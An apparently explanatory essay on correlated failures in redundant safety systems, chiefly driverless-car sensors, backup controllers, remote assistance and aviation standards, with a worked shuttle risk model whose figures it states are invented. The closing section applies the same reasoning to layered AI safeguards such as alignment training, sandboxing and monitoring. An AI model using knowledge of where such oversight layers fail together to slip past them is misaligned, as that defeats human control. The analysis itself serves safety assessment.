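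The simulator must also reproduce how one condition affects both channels. If it generates camera errors and radar errors separately, they will look independent because the programmers assumed they were. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a driving simulator is as hard as validating the driving itself. A simulator can match reality for one version of the software but fail to match it for the next, because that version makes a strange manoeuvre and the simulator leaves out how other drivers would react. Their argument is about the car's decisions. They propose using recorded data to validate its sensing, where the car's own behaviour has less effect on what it encounters.

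A structural argument tries to show that no single cause could reach both channels. Butler and Finelli accept one for physical faults in computers that have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. They consider independence a reasonable assumption there, but not one that can be proved or tested. They reject the argument for software because software faults come from human reasoning, which separate housings don't isolate. The argument for a possibly perfect channel is also structural, since it relies on the channel being simple enough for engineers to check completely.

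Structural arguments need no failure data, so they can support claims about failure rates too low for any test to demonstrate. However, they are only sound if the list of possible shared causes is complete. A list for Fukushima's generators could easily have left out the flooding of their switchgear.

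## Backups in driverless vehicles and aircraft

Engineers use four main kinds of backup in driverless vehicles, often in the same vehicle. Each one relies on a different kind of independence.

| Architecture | What happens when something fails | Independence it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated hardware | A second computer, brake circuit or power supply takes over | No shared supply, location or design fault disables both copies |
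| Different sensors | A vote or a fusion program combines what the sensors report | The same scene doesn't mislead several sensors |
| Simplex | A simple, verified controller overrules a complex one | Whatever misleads the complex controller leaves the simple one correct |
| Safe stop | The vehicle brakes to a halt or pulls over | The vehicle detects the fault, and the fault spares the equipment for stopping |

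With duplicated hardware, two identical computers might receive the same inputs while a monitor compares their outputs. A disagreement reveals a fault but not which computer has it. With three computers, a majority vote can identify the faulty one, so the vehicle can keep driving. Neither arrangement protects against a fault in the program that all the computers run, which is the kind of fault that occurred on Ariane 5.

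Different sensors are separate channels only if each can do the job alone. Among the several designs Gottschalk and colleagues list, one has a single neural network that takes in data from every sensor. In another, each sensor has its own network and a later stage combines the results. The first design has only one channel, so developers have to test it as a whole. *Redundant Perception and State Estimation for Reliable Autonomous Racing* (2018) makes a similar distinction between fusion and redundancy. If a car gets distances from one sensor and object types from another, it loses one kind of information when either sensor fails. The race car in that paper uses its camera and its lidar separately to find the position and colour of the landmarks along the track.

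A driverless car can respond to a failure by stopping safely, which is simpler than continuing to drive. Aircraft lack this option, so an airliner that loses its hydraulics still has to fly to a runway. But the car makes this stop only if it detects a problem, and nothing triggers it if a sensor is working normally and the software overlooks a pedestrian.

### A simple layer that can overrule a learned one

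The computer scientist Lui Sha developed Simplex for control systems. A complex controller runs the system while a simple, verified one stands by, and a monitor switches to the simple one when the system approaches an unsafe state. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Perception Simplex, a version for detecting obstacles. In Perception Simplex, the complex layer uses machine learning, and the safety layer uses lidar and geometry. If the complex layer misses a dangerous obstacle that the safety layer has detected, the safety layer stops the car.

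The safety layer is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the detection program. This sets a maximum safe speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The layer is then certain to detect an obstacle 0.7 metres high from 50 metres away. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 48 mph. For an obstacle 0.4 metres high, the distance is 20 metres and the safe speed is about 29 mph.

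The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

1. If the safety layer approves an action, the action is safe.
2. The car starts in a safe state, and from every safe state the safety layer has an action that leads to another one.
3. The safety layer operates within the conditions for which engineers verified it, and has no faults there.
4. Every sensor works correctly.
5. Obstacles are stationary. The guarantee also covers obstacles moving away from the car, but not those crossing its path.
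6. The brakes work.

This resembles the earlier argument for a possibly perfect channel, with the probability of imperfection set to zero inside the verified conditions. The remaining risk is that the complex layer fails while the car is outside those conditions. The two events may well be related, since a damaged lidar can give both layers bad data. Bansal and colleagues leave sensor failures to other methods.

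### When the safety layer uses learned outputs

Perception Simplex often stops the car unnecessarily because it treats an obstacle in the next lane as if it were in the car's own. Synergistic Simplex reduces this problem partly by letting the safety layer report which limits the learned layer's plan has broken and request a new plan. The safety layer accepts the new plan only if it passes the same check, and otherwise brakes. Since the safety layer still checks every action, the original guarantee holds.

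The second change is riskier because the safety layer starts to use the learned layer's estimate of where the lanes are. Bansal and colleagues say that standards for safety-critical systems prohibit safety layers from using unverified learned outputs, and they set out when an exception would preserve the guarantee. They draw the software as a graph, with an arrow wherever a fault in one function can spread to another.

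| Position of the learned function | Example | May the safety layer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| No path of arrows to or from the obstacle detector | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream of the obstacle detector | Preparing the sensor data | No, since one fault could then mislead both layers |
| Downstream of the obstacle detector | Planning a route around obstacles | Not allowed, since it would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover |

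With lane detection, the guarantee becomes conditional. If the obstacle detector fails and lane detection is correct, the car remains safe. If both fail, the new link adds risk. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes a dangerous action directly, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so when nothing overrules it, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both functions have failed, the probability of a dangerous action is:

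Perception Simplex: f₁

Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

No safety layer: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

With f₁ = 0.3, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, these come to 0.30, 0.58 and 0.86. Bansal and colleagues accept the increase because wrong lane estimates, like faulty brakes, are dangerous in any design, and neither version of Simplex is designed to handle them. This defence is reasonable for large lane errors, but weaker for a brief error that would be harmless if it didn't cause the safety layer to ignore an obstacle.

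"Independent" here means only that neither function supplies input to the other. Lane and obstacle detection use the same sensors, so glare or a fault in shared data could affect both. Suppose the obstacle detector fails in 1 situation in 10,000 and lane detection in 1 in 1,000. If lane detection is wrong in a tenth of the situations where the obstacle detector fails, both fail 100 times as often as the product rule predicts. The proof holds whether or not the failures are correlated, but it doesn't show how often the car will be outside the guarantee.

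Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in CARLA, a driving simulator, by making the learned layer ignore a parked obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed in all 10 runs using the learned layer alone, but never crashed using either version of Simplex. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the car never crashed under any system, but it finished only 10 per cent of its routes with Perception Simplex. Using the lane estimates raised this to 70 per cent. In a separate simulator, requesting a new plan from the learned layer let the car finish 29 of 39 routes.

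The CARLA runs took place in clear daylight with no other traffic, so they didn't include conditions that might mislead both layers. Ten runs without a crash are also consistent with a crash rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The case for safety therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions. The simulations mainly show how much unnecessary braking the design avoids.

### Whether sensors miss the same objects

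Much of the early work on dependence between sensors calculated its effect without measuring the dependence itself. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, consider three identical lidars or radars with a majority vote, each making a dangerous error once in 10 million hours. If the errors are independent, the system fails at a rate of 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ per hour. A correlation of 0.00001 raises this to about 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour, roughly 7 million times as high.

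The ratio is so large partly because the model counts a system error only when two sensors err in the same 0.05-second measurement cycle. Real errors can last longer. If each lasted two seconds, independent errors would overlap about 80 times as often. For a system that may fail once in 10 million hours, the model gives a required test time of 40 hours per sensor if the sensors are independent. With two-second errors, this rises to about 350 hours. If the sensors always fail together, the required time is 19 million hours.

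Measuring a sensor's errors normally requires people to label what was really on the road. *Exploiting Redundancy for Reliability Analysis of Sensor Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) proposed estimating each sensor's reliability by comparing it with the others, and tested the method on simulated data. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) tested it on real data from five sensors with overlapping views, and got estimates of the same order of magnitude as those from labelled data. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used data from Waymo and found that close estimates are possible, but that the results change with the settings. Like any comparison between channels,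 these methods can't reveal an object that every sensor misses.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Cao, Jaber and colleagues avoided this by using labelled objects. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes and recorded which of them found each object. The table covers 187,544 objects in nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The miss rates are calculated from their results, and the last two columns compare them with what we would expect if the two detectors missed objects independently.

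| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Product rule | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 12.1% | 0.49 |
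| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| Bicycles | 64.5% | 60.2% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 0.31 |

In every row, the two detectors missed the same object more often than the product rule predicts. Within 10 metres, the lidar detector missed 28 per cent of the objects that the camera detector had missed, compared with 13 per cent of those the camera detector had found. The second sensor was still useful, since counting an object as found if either detector found it would have cut the misses within 10 metres to a third of those with lidar alone.

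Distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect, but this explains only part of the dependence. The table's figures imply that about 8, 42, 29 and 21 per cent of the objects fall into the four distance bands. If the detectors had erred independently within each band, both would have missed about 23.6 per cent of all objects. Distance therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap between 21.3 and 31.2 per cent. Size, the number of lidar points and the view of the object matter too. Among distant pedestrians with few lidar points, for example, both detectors missed 82 per cent. An object hidden behind a lorry is hard for any type of sensor on the same car to detect.

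These miss rates are far too high for a car on the road. The detectors were research models, and Cao and colleagues judged them on individual frames, counting a badly placed detection as a miss. They note that the results depend on which two detectors they compare. It would be wrong to apply the correlation of 0.40 to a commercial vehicle with much rarer errors. But sensor diversity alone didn't make these errors independent, and designers who rely on independence would have to show why their own sensors are different. The comparison didn't include radar.

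*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives reasons why radar might help in some cases but not others. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while radar still measures distances correctly, so treating the two as independent works fairly well in that case. It works less well for calibration faults, because software that has the wrong position or angle for a sensor places objects in the wrong part of the scene, even though each sensor appears healthy. Faults that combine outside disturbance with wear can also look like ordinary clutter, and a detector designed for single faults may miss them.

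A vehicle might try to recognize difficult scenes by checking how confident its networks are. Gottschalk and colleagues tested a version of this idea on small image datasets, sorting the images by the networks' uncertainty into eight groups. Even for two networks with different designs and separate training data, the correlation between their errors on handwritten letters was about 0.27 in the most uncertain group and close to 1 in the most confident groups. When both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was usually wrong too. A safe stop triggered by low confidence would miss many of these joint errors.

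The way a vehicle combines its sensors also affects which errors matter. With Cao and colleagues' two detectors, a vehicle that brakes when either one finds an object misses 31.2 per cent of objects, while a vehicle that waits for both to agree misses 62.2 per cent. Braking on either detector also means braking more often for objects that aren't there, and developers who find this unacceptable may weaken the rule, as happened before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

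### A driver who has little to do

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Uber's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

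Several backups should have helped:

- Uber's software could brake in an emergency, but its developers had added a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms. The delay also gave the driver time to act.
- The driver was supposed to watch the road, but she was looking at her phone.
- The car's manufacturer had fitted its own automatic braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving.
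- Uber had earlier put a second person in its test cars, but had stopped doing so some months before the crash.

With the manufacturer's braking off and the second person gone, the software and the driver were the only channels left. They were not independent, because the software's delay relied on the driver to act but gave her almost no warning. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road. It also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for not addressing automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works.

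Improving a machine can make its human backup less reliable, because the person becomes complacent. Suppose a driverless system needs correcting every 10 miles and the driver misses 1 problem in 1,000. An uncorrected error then happens every 10,000 miles. Developers improve the system until it needs correcting only every 1,000 miles, but the driver's attention drifts and she now misses 1 problem in 20. Uncorrected errors now happen every 20,000 miles, so a system that is 100 times better has made the combination only twice as good. An analyst who assumed that the driver still missed 1 problem in 1,000 would predict an uncorrected error every million miles.

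A Simplex layer with the assumptions above would not have guaranteed safety in Tempe either, because the pedestrian was crossing the car's path.

### Many cars asking for help at once

Remote staff can act as a human backup for driverless cars, with each person helping many cars. The product rule might work when one car needs help on an ordinary day, but a single event can make a whole fleet need help at the same time.

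On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost electricity and that driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and a concentrated burst of requests created a backlog. In some cases, the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in groups. It didn't say how many cars had been stuck or how long they had waited.

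Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help about once every 10 hours, and remote staff can answer 300 requests an hour. Staff would receive about 100 requests in an ordinary hour, and if the cars asked independently at that rate, more than 300 in one hour would be almost impossible. During a power failure, each car might meet 12 dark traffic lights an hour and ask for help at 1 in 20 of them, so staff would receive 600 requests an hour. After one hour, 300 cars would be waiting, and a new request would wait another hour to be answered.

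Remote staff are therefore a shared component with limited capacity, like the power lines that failed in 1965. The cars' safe stop also became a wider hazard, because many stationary cars can block fire engines and ambulances, even though one is only a small obstruction. The analyst has to assess the stop for the whole fleet as well as for each car.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment as a precaution. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) and Waymo's own account, the company is responding with a software update that gives cars information about power failures so that they can cross junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes a human check at some junctions and makes more cars depend on the same information and software, so a mistake in either could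 affect the whole fleet.

### Proof of independence in aviation and car standards

For passenger aircraft, engineers generally follow ARP4761A, guidelines that the engineering society SAE International issued in December 2023. The target probability of a catastrophic failure is at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and no single failure may cause one. Engineers use three analyses to look for shared causes of failures that their fault trees treat as independent.

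| Analysis | What engineers look for | Example from an earlier accident |
|---|---|---|
| Zonal safety analysis | Equipment in one part of the aircraft that a leak, loose part or maintenance error there could damage together | Three hydraulic systems meeting in the DC-10's tail |
| Particular risk analysis | Everything that one event, such as a bird strike or an engine burst, could reach | Debris from the DC-10's tail engine |
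| Common mode analysis | Faults that redundant parts could share through their software, design or manufacture | Two identical guidance units on Ariane 5 |

Most of the evidence describes the design, including where the pipes run, what fragments could hit, and which parts come from the same batch or run the same program. If engineers find a problem, they might move a channel or require stricter development of the software. They generally don't have to measure how often channels fail together, which would be impractical at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

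A small dependence that the analysis misses can therefore still matter. Under the product rule, two channels that each fail at 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour meet the target for an hour's flight. With a beta factor of only 1 per cent, both would fail together at 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 300 times the target.

The main car standard, ISO 26262, uses integrity levels from A to D, with D the strictest. A developer can split a level D requirement between two channels, for example by building each to level B, if the channels are sufficiently independent. This resembles the product rule because independence justifies replacing one rigorously developed channel with two less rigorously developed ones. It isn't a literal use of the rule, since the levels describe how rigorous the development must be rather than the probability of failure.

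To justify the split, the developer carries out a dependent-failure analysis, which must cover both common causes, such as a shared software library, and cascades, in which one failure triggers another. The developer must show that such failures are impossible or that the design controls them well enough. As in aviation, the developer relies mainly on reasoning about the design instead of a measured joint failure rate. The analysis works best for causes that engineers can trace on a diagram, such as a wire, a chip or a block of memory.

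Two electrically separate sensors may overlook the same pedestrian even when every component is working as its designers intended. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from the limits of a system that hasn't broken. ISO 21448 requires developers to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it sets no limit on how often two sensors may err together. A developer could therefore pass ISO 26262's dependent-failure analysis and still know little about how often both sensors miss the same object.

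The aviation methods could, in principle, cover somewhat more. Engineers could treat fog as a particular risk, like a bird strike, and trace its effect on every sensor. They could also treat shared training data as a common mode. But both approaches require someone to name the condition in advance, and many of the joint misses that Cao and colleagues recorded involved ordinary objects that were merely small, distant or partly hidden. To find such misses, a developer needs labelled driving data and a count, for each condition, of the objects that both channels missed.

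## A worked risk model for a driverless shuttle

A developer who lacks such counts can still build a risk model from estimates and find out which estimates matter most. The example here is a driverless shuttle on a fixed route through a town, and all its figures are invented. A hazardous demand is an occasion when the shuttle will hit someone unless it stops. The shuttle has three channels for stopping. Channel A is the main driving system, with cameras, lidar and a neural network. Channel B is a backup with its own radar and a smaller network. Channel C is a remote operator, who can send a stop command when the shuttle's software raises an alert.

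On average, A fails on 1 hazardous demand in 1,000, B on 1 in 100 and C on 1 in 10. The product rule gives a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁶. At that rate, a fleet that met 10,000 hazardous demands a year would have one collision a century.

The model covers only stopping, which isn't always enough. The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* describes a minor collision in Las Vegas on 8 November 2017, involving a shuttle carrying seven passengers and an attendant. The attendant considered moving the shuttle manually but had very little time, and the controller was in an enclosed space at the end of the passenger compartment. To cover collisions like this, an analyst would need a second model for moving the shuttle out of the way.

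### What the channels share

The analyst lists what the channels have in common before estimating any dependence.

| Shared item | How it reaches the channels | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Power | All three channels need the shuttle's battery to work the brakes | A separate fault |
| Weather | Fog and spray affect the sensors and the operator's video | Higher failure probabilities in bad weather |
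| Training data | A, B and the program that alerts the operator learned from the same recordings | Design fault |
| Maps | A, B and the alert program use one map | Design fault |
| Maintenance | One crew calibrates every sensor | None yet |
| Network | C needs it, while A and B don't | Part of C's failure probability |

The list should include services outside the vehicle. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power failure knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights. A similar failure in the shuttle's town could increase the number of hazardous demands at dark junctions and cut off the remote operator, even if the shuttle's battery still worked.

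Equipment that seems local may also depend on the network. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* adds that Apollo Go cited "network issues" and that emergency systems inside the cars reportedly failed too. These reports are second-hand and the company hasn't explained further, so the analyst can't estimate a failure rate from them, but they are a reason to check whether B or the shuttle's emergency button needs a connection.

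C's average also doesn't show that shuttles can depend on each other, because one operator may have to help several at once. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stopped taxis in San Francisco were blocking others. It suggests that clearing them may be difficult if the company's remote assistance treats each car as independent.

### Adding the shared causes

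Suppose the battery or its wiring fails on 1 hazardous demand in a million. This fault disables every channel, so it is a single-member cut set and raises the total from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Brakes that engage automatically when the power fails would remove this cut set.

Next, suppose 2 per cent of hazardous demands come in bad weather, when all the channels are much more likely to fail. Each channel's average failure probability stays the same, so its failure probability in other weather must be lower than the average. Channel A has a failure probability of 0.001 on average and 0.03 in bad weather, so in other weather it is (0.001 − 0.02 × 0.03)/0.98, or about 0.00041.

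| Channel | All demands | Bad weather | Other weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.00041 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0061 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.092 |

If the channels fail independently once the weather is fixed, then:

P(all fail, bad weather) = 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6.0 × 10⁻⁵

P(all fail, other weather) = 0.98 × 0.00041 × 0.0061 × 0.092 = 2 × 10⁻⁷

These two terms replace the original product.

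Finally, suppose 1 per cent of A's failures come from a design fault that also defeats B and C. For example, a type of road user may be missing from the training data, so A and B don't recognize it and the software doesn't alert the operator. Such faults add 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵, to the total. We have counted these failures of A twice, here and in the weather terms, which overstates the total by less than 1 per cent.

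| Model | Joint failure probability |
|---|---|
| Product rule | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| With the power fault | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| With the power fault and weather | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| With the power fault, weather and design fault | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last figure is about 70 times the product, so the fleet would have a collision about every 17 months instead of once a century. About 85 per cent of those collisions would happen in bad weather, which accounts for only 2 per cent of the demands. If the analyst assumed nothing about dependence, the upper bound would be A's own failure probability, 10⁻³, or ten collisions a year.

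### Three ways to lower the risk

The company could halve A's failures, add a fourth channel or stop driving in bad weather. The fourth channel, D, is a thermal camera that fails on 1 demand in 10 on average and half the time in bad weather. It uses the same battery and has the same design fault.

| Option | Product rule | Best estimate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
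| Halve A's failures | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Add D | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Don't drive in bad weather | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The fourth channel, D, is the worst of the three options according to the best estimate, although the product rule ranks it first. D halves the weather term but doesn't reduce the risk from the power fault or the design fault. If the company trained D on separate data so that it didn't share the design fault, the total would fall to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, slightly better than halving A's failures. The gain is modest because 60 per cent of A's failures happen in bad weather, when D often fails too.

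The figure for halving A's failures assumes that they halve in all weather. Engineers could also halve the total by removing only a sixth of the failures in bad weather and every failure in other weather. A's overall failure rate would be the same, but the joint failure probability would be 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, higher than with the fourth channel.

Not driving in bad weather reduces the joint failure probability by a factor of about 13, to 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, of which the design fault contributes 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. This option needs no new equipment on the shuttle, but the company has to recognize bad weather in time. If a tenth of the bad-weather demands still occurred, because a storm arrived early or a forecast was wrong, the probability would rise to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. It would still be lower than with A's failures halved as long as the company avoided slightly more than half of the bad-weather demands.

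Waymo adopted a restriction of this kind in 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. It detected the water and slowed down, but kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away. The defect affected all 3,791 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from roads more likely to flood. It was still developing the final remedy in early May, so the restriction provided some protection before a redesign was ready.

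The restriction also left San Antonio without Waymo service for weeks, in what The Washington Times calls the company's longest shutdown. The shuttle model leaves out this kind of disruption and the risk to passengers who walk or drive through the storm instead.

### Changing the uncertain inputs

Three of the invented inputs describe dependence: the power fault's probability, the share of demands in bad weather, and the fraction of A's failures that come from the design fault. The next table shows joint failures per million hazardous demands when each input changes by a factor of ten, where possible. The other two inputs and the channels' average failure probabilities stay fixed.

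| Input changed | No change to the shuttle | Halve A's failures | Add D | Don't drive in bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 36 | 41 | 5.3 |
| Power fault 10⁻⁷ | 70 | 35 | 40 | 4.4 |
| Power fault 10⁻⁵ | 80 | 45 | 50 | 14 |
| Design fault 0.1% of A's failures | 62 | 31.6 | 32.0 | 1.6 |
| Design fault 10% of A's failures | 161 | 81 | 131 | 42 |
| Bad weather 0.2% of demands | 18 | 9.4 | 14 | 11 |
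| Bad weather 3.3% of demands | 111 | 56 | 61 | 1.0 |

The share of demands in bad weather can't rise tenfold, to 20 per cent. A fails on 3 per cent of bad-weather demands and 0.1 per cent of all demands, so bad weather can account for at most 3.3 per cent of demands. At that share, all of A's failures would happen in bad weather.

Changing the power fault or the design fault doesn't affect the order of the options, although the first two are almost equal when the design fault causes 0.1 per cent of A's failures. That fraction would have to fall below about 0.02 per cent for the fourth channel to come out ahead.

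The weather input does change the order of the options. When bad weather makes up less than about 0.3 per cent of hazardous demands, halving A's failures becomes the best option. The company should therefore measure this share before spending much on refining the other two inputs. It is also the easiest of the three to measure, because the company can match its logs to weather records.

The table doesn't test the assumption that the channels fail independently in bad weather. In the model, A has a 3 per cent chance of failing on a bad-weather demand, and if it does, there is a 1-in-10 chance that B and C both fail too. If B and C always failed when A did, the total would be about 6.1 × 10⁻⁴, close to the ceiling, and the case for not driving in bad weather would be even stronger.

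*Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) examines how cyberattacks and random hardware faults combine in connected vehicles. It compares five forms of dependence and finds that the joint failure probability changes monotonically with the dependence parameters, never reversing direction as a parameter increases. If the same is true of another model, an analyst can get the full range of joint failure probabilities from the lowest and highest plausible values of a parameter. The range applies only to the chosen form of dependence.

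Dependence between failures has much less effect in some vehicle models. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models a car whose driving policy, the software that chooses what the car does, is more likely to fail when perception has failed. Raising that conditional failure rate had little effect on safety, because the policy could also cause an accident while perception was working, and with the chosen figures such accidents were far more common than simultaneous failures. In the shuttle model, by contrast, every collision requires all the channels to fail together.

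### A procedure for other systems

The same approach works for other systems with backups:

1. Define the function and what counts as a demand, then list what the channels share. Include outside services such as the electricity grid and mobile networks.
2. Model each known shared cause explicitly. A fault tree is enough for a first estimate, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that fault trees may not easily accommodate common causes that engineers discover during development. Its validation uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the state of its causes. Weather can then be a single cause with an arrow to every channel.
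3. Add a residual term for causes that nobody has listed or modelled. The shuttle model has no term for maintenance errors or cyberattacks. If these and other causes turned a further 1 per cent of A's failures into total failures, the joint failure probability would rise from 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁵. With no driving in bad weather, it would rise from 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 9.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the residual matters more once the company has removed the largest known cause.
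4. Report the product, the best estimate and the ceiling together. For the shuttle, these are 10⁻⁶, 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. A reader can then see how much the result depends on assumptions about dependence.
5. Vary each uncertain input and report any change in the order of the options.
6. Name the evidence behind every dependence figure, even if it is only a guess.

For the shuttle, the entry under the last step would be "invented" for every figure. A real operator could collect better evidence for some figures than for others.

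| Dependence figure | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demands in bad weather | Logs of hazardous demands, matched to weather records | A mild year gives too low a figure |
| Failures in bad weather | Recorded or staged demands in fog, heavy rain and snow | Staged demands may be easier than real ones |
| Power fault | Failure records for the battery and wiring | Records may come from other kinds of vehicle |
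| Design fault | Expert judgement, a checklist or a value from another industry | No direct record of the shuttle's own faults |

The operator could check the model against about 1,000 bad-weather demands. The model predicts that A would fail on 30 of them, both A and B on 6, and all three channels on 3. If the operator found 15 triple failures instead, the assumption that the channels fail independently in bad weather would clearly be wrong. The same number of demands spread over all weather would probably include no triple failures.

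The demands have to include severe conditions. Waymo says its confirmation requests were effective in smaller power failures before the backlog in San Francisco. A shuttle operator who tested channel C only in light rain could make a similar mistake.

For the design fault, the operator might borrow the US reactor value of 0.0047 for groups of three. That is about half the 1 per cent in the shuttle model, but a value from reactors is little evidence about a gap in a neural network's training data.

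### Invented figures and false precision

A critic could object that a model with invented inputs gives false precision. The result of 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ looks like a measurement, but nobody has measured the 1 per cent or the power fault. A company could also choose 1 per cent because it gives an acceptable total, and a regulator would have no records to dispute it. Multiplying the three failure probabilities might then seem more honest, since each was measured in tests.

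As with values borrowed for new technology, leaving out dependence figures sets them to zero. The product rule treats the shared battery as unable to fail and assumes that a storm affects none of the channels. Those assumptions are much harder to believe than the invented values. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* likewise says that risk assessments must model the dependence that remains between different types of sensor.

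The reply is a good reason to include a dependence term, but it doesn't justify any particular value. The sensitivity test helps separate conclusions that depend on the invented values from those that don't. With no change to the shuttle, the joint failure probability ranges from 18 to 161 per million, so it is at least 18 times the product in every row. Not driving in bad weather is the best option in six of the seven rows. The company could reasonably act on both findings, and it should publish the range instead of a single figure with two digits.

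The model gives much weaker support to a claim that the shuttle is safe enough. Suppose a regulator allows at most 100 joint failures per million hazardous demands. The best estimate of 71 meets the limit, but the figures in two rows of the table exceed it, and the company has no evidence to rule them out. If the shuttle doesn't drive in bad weather, the highest figure is 42, so the claim holds under every change in the table. The regulator would still have to ask whether the company can recognize bad weather in time, and whether the design fault could cause more than 10 per cent of A's failures.

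## Layered safeguards on AI models

Companies that develop large AI models also use several safeguards at once, because none is reliable enough alone. Alignment training teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. Containment limits what the model can reach, for example by running it in a sandbox, a closed software environment with few privileges. In monitoring, people or other programs watch the model's actions so that someone can stop it. Safety engineers call this approach defence in depth. They often picture it as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in all the slices line up.

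Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of combining safety techniques depends on whether they fail independently. If a developer uses ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, and the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If the failures always coincide, that probability is 0.1, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Even with a beta factor of 10 per cent, all ten fail together with probability 0.01.

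### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

To find out where real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai compare seven of them:

- **Human feedback (RLHF):** people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common.
- **AI feedback (RLAIF):** an AI model does some or all of the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalization:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which may end up better than its supervisor.
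- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.
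- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

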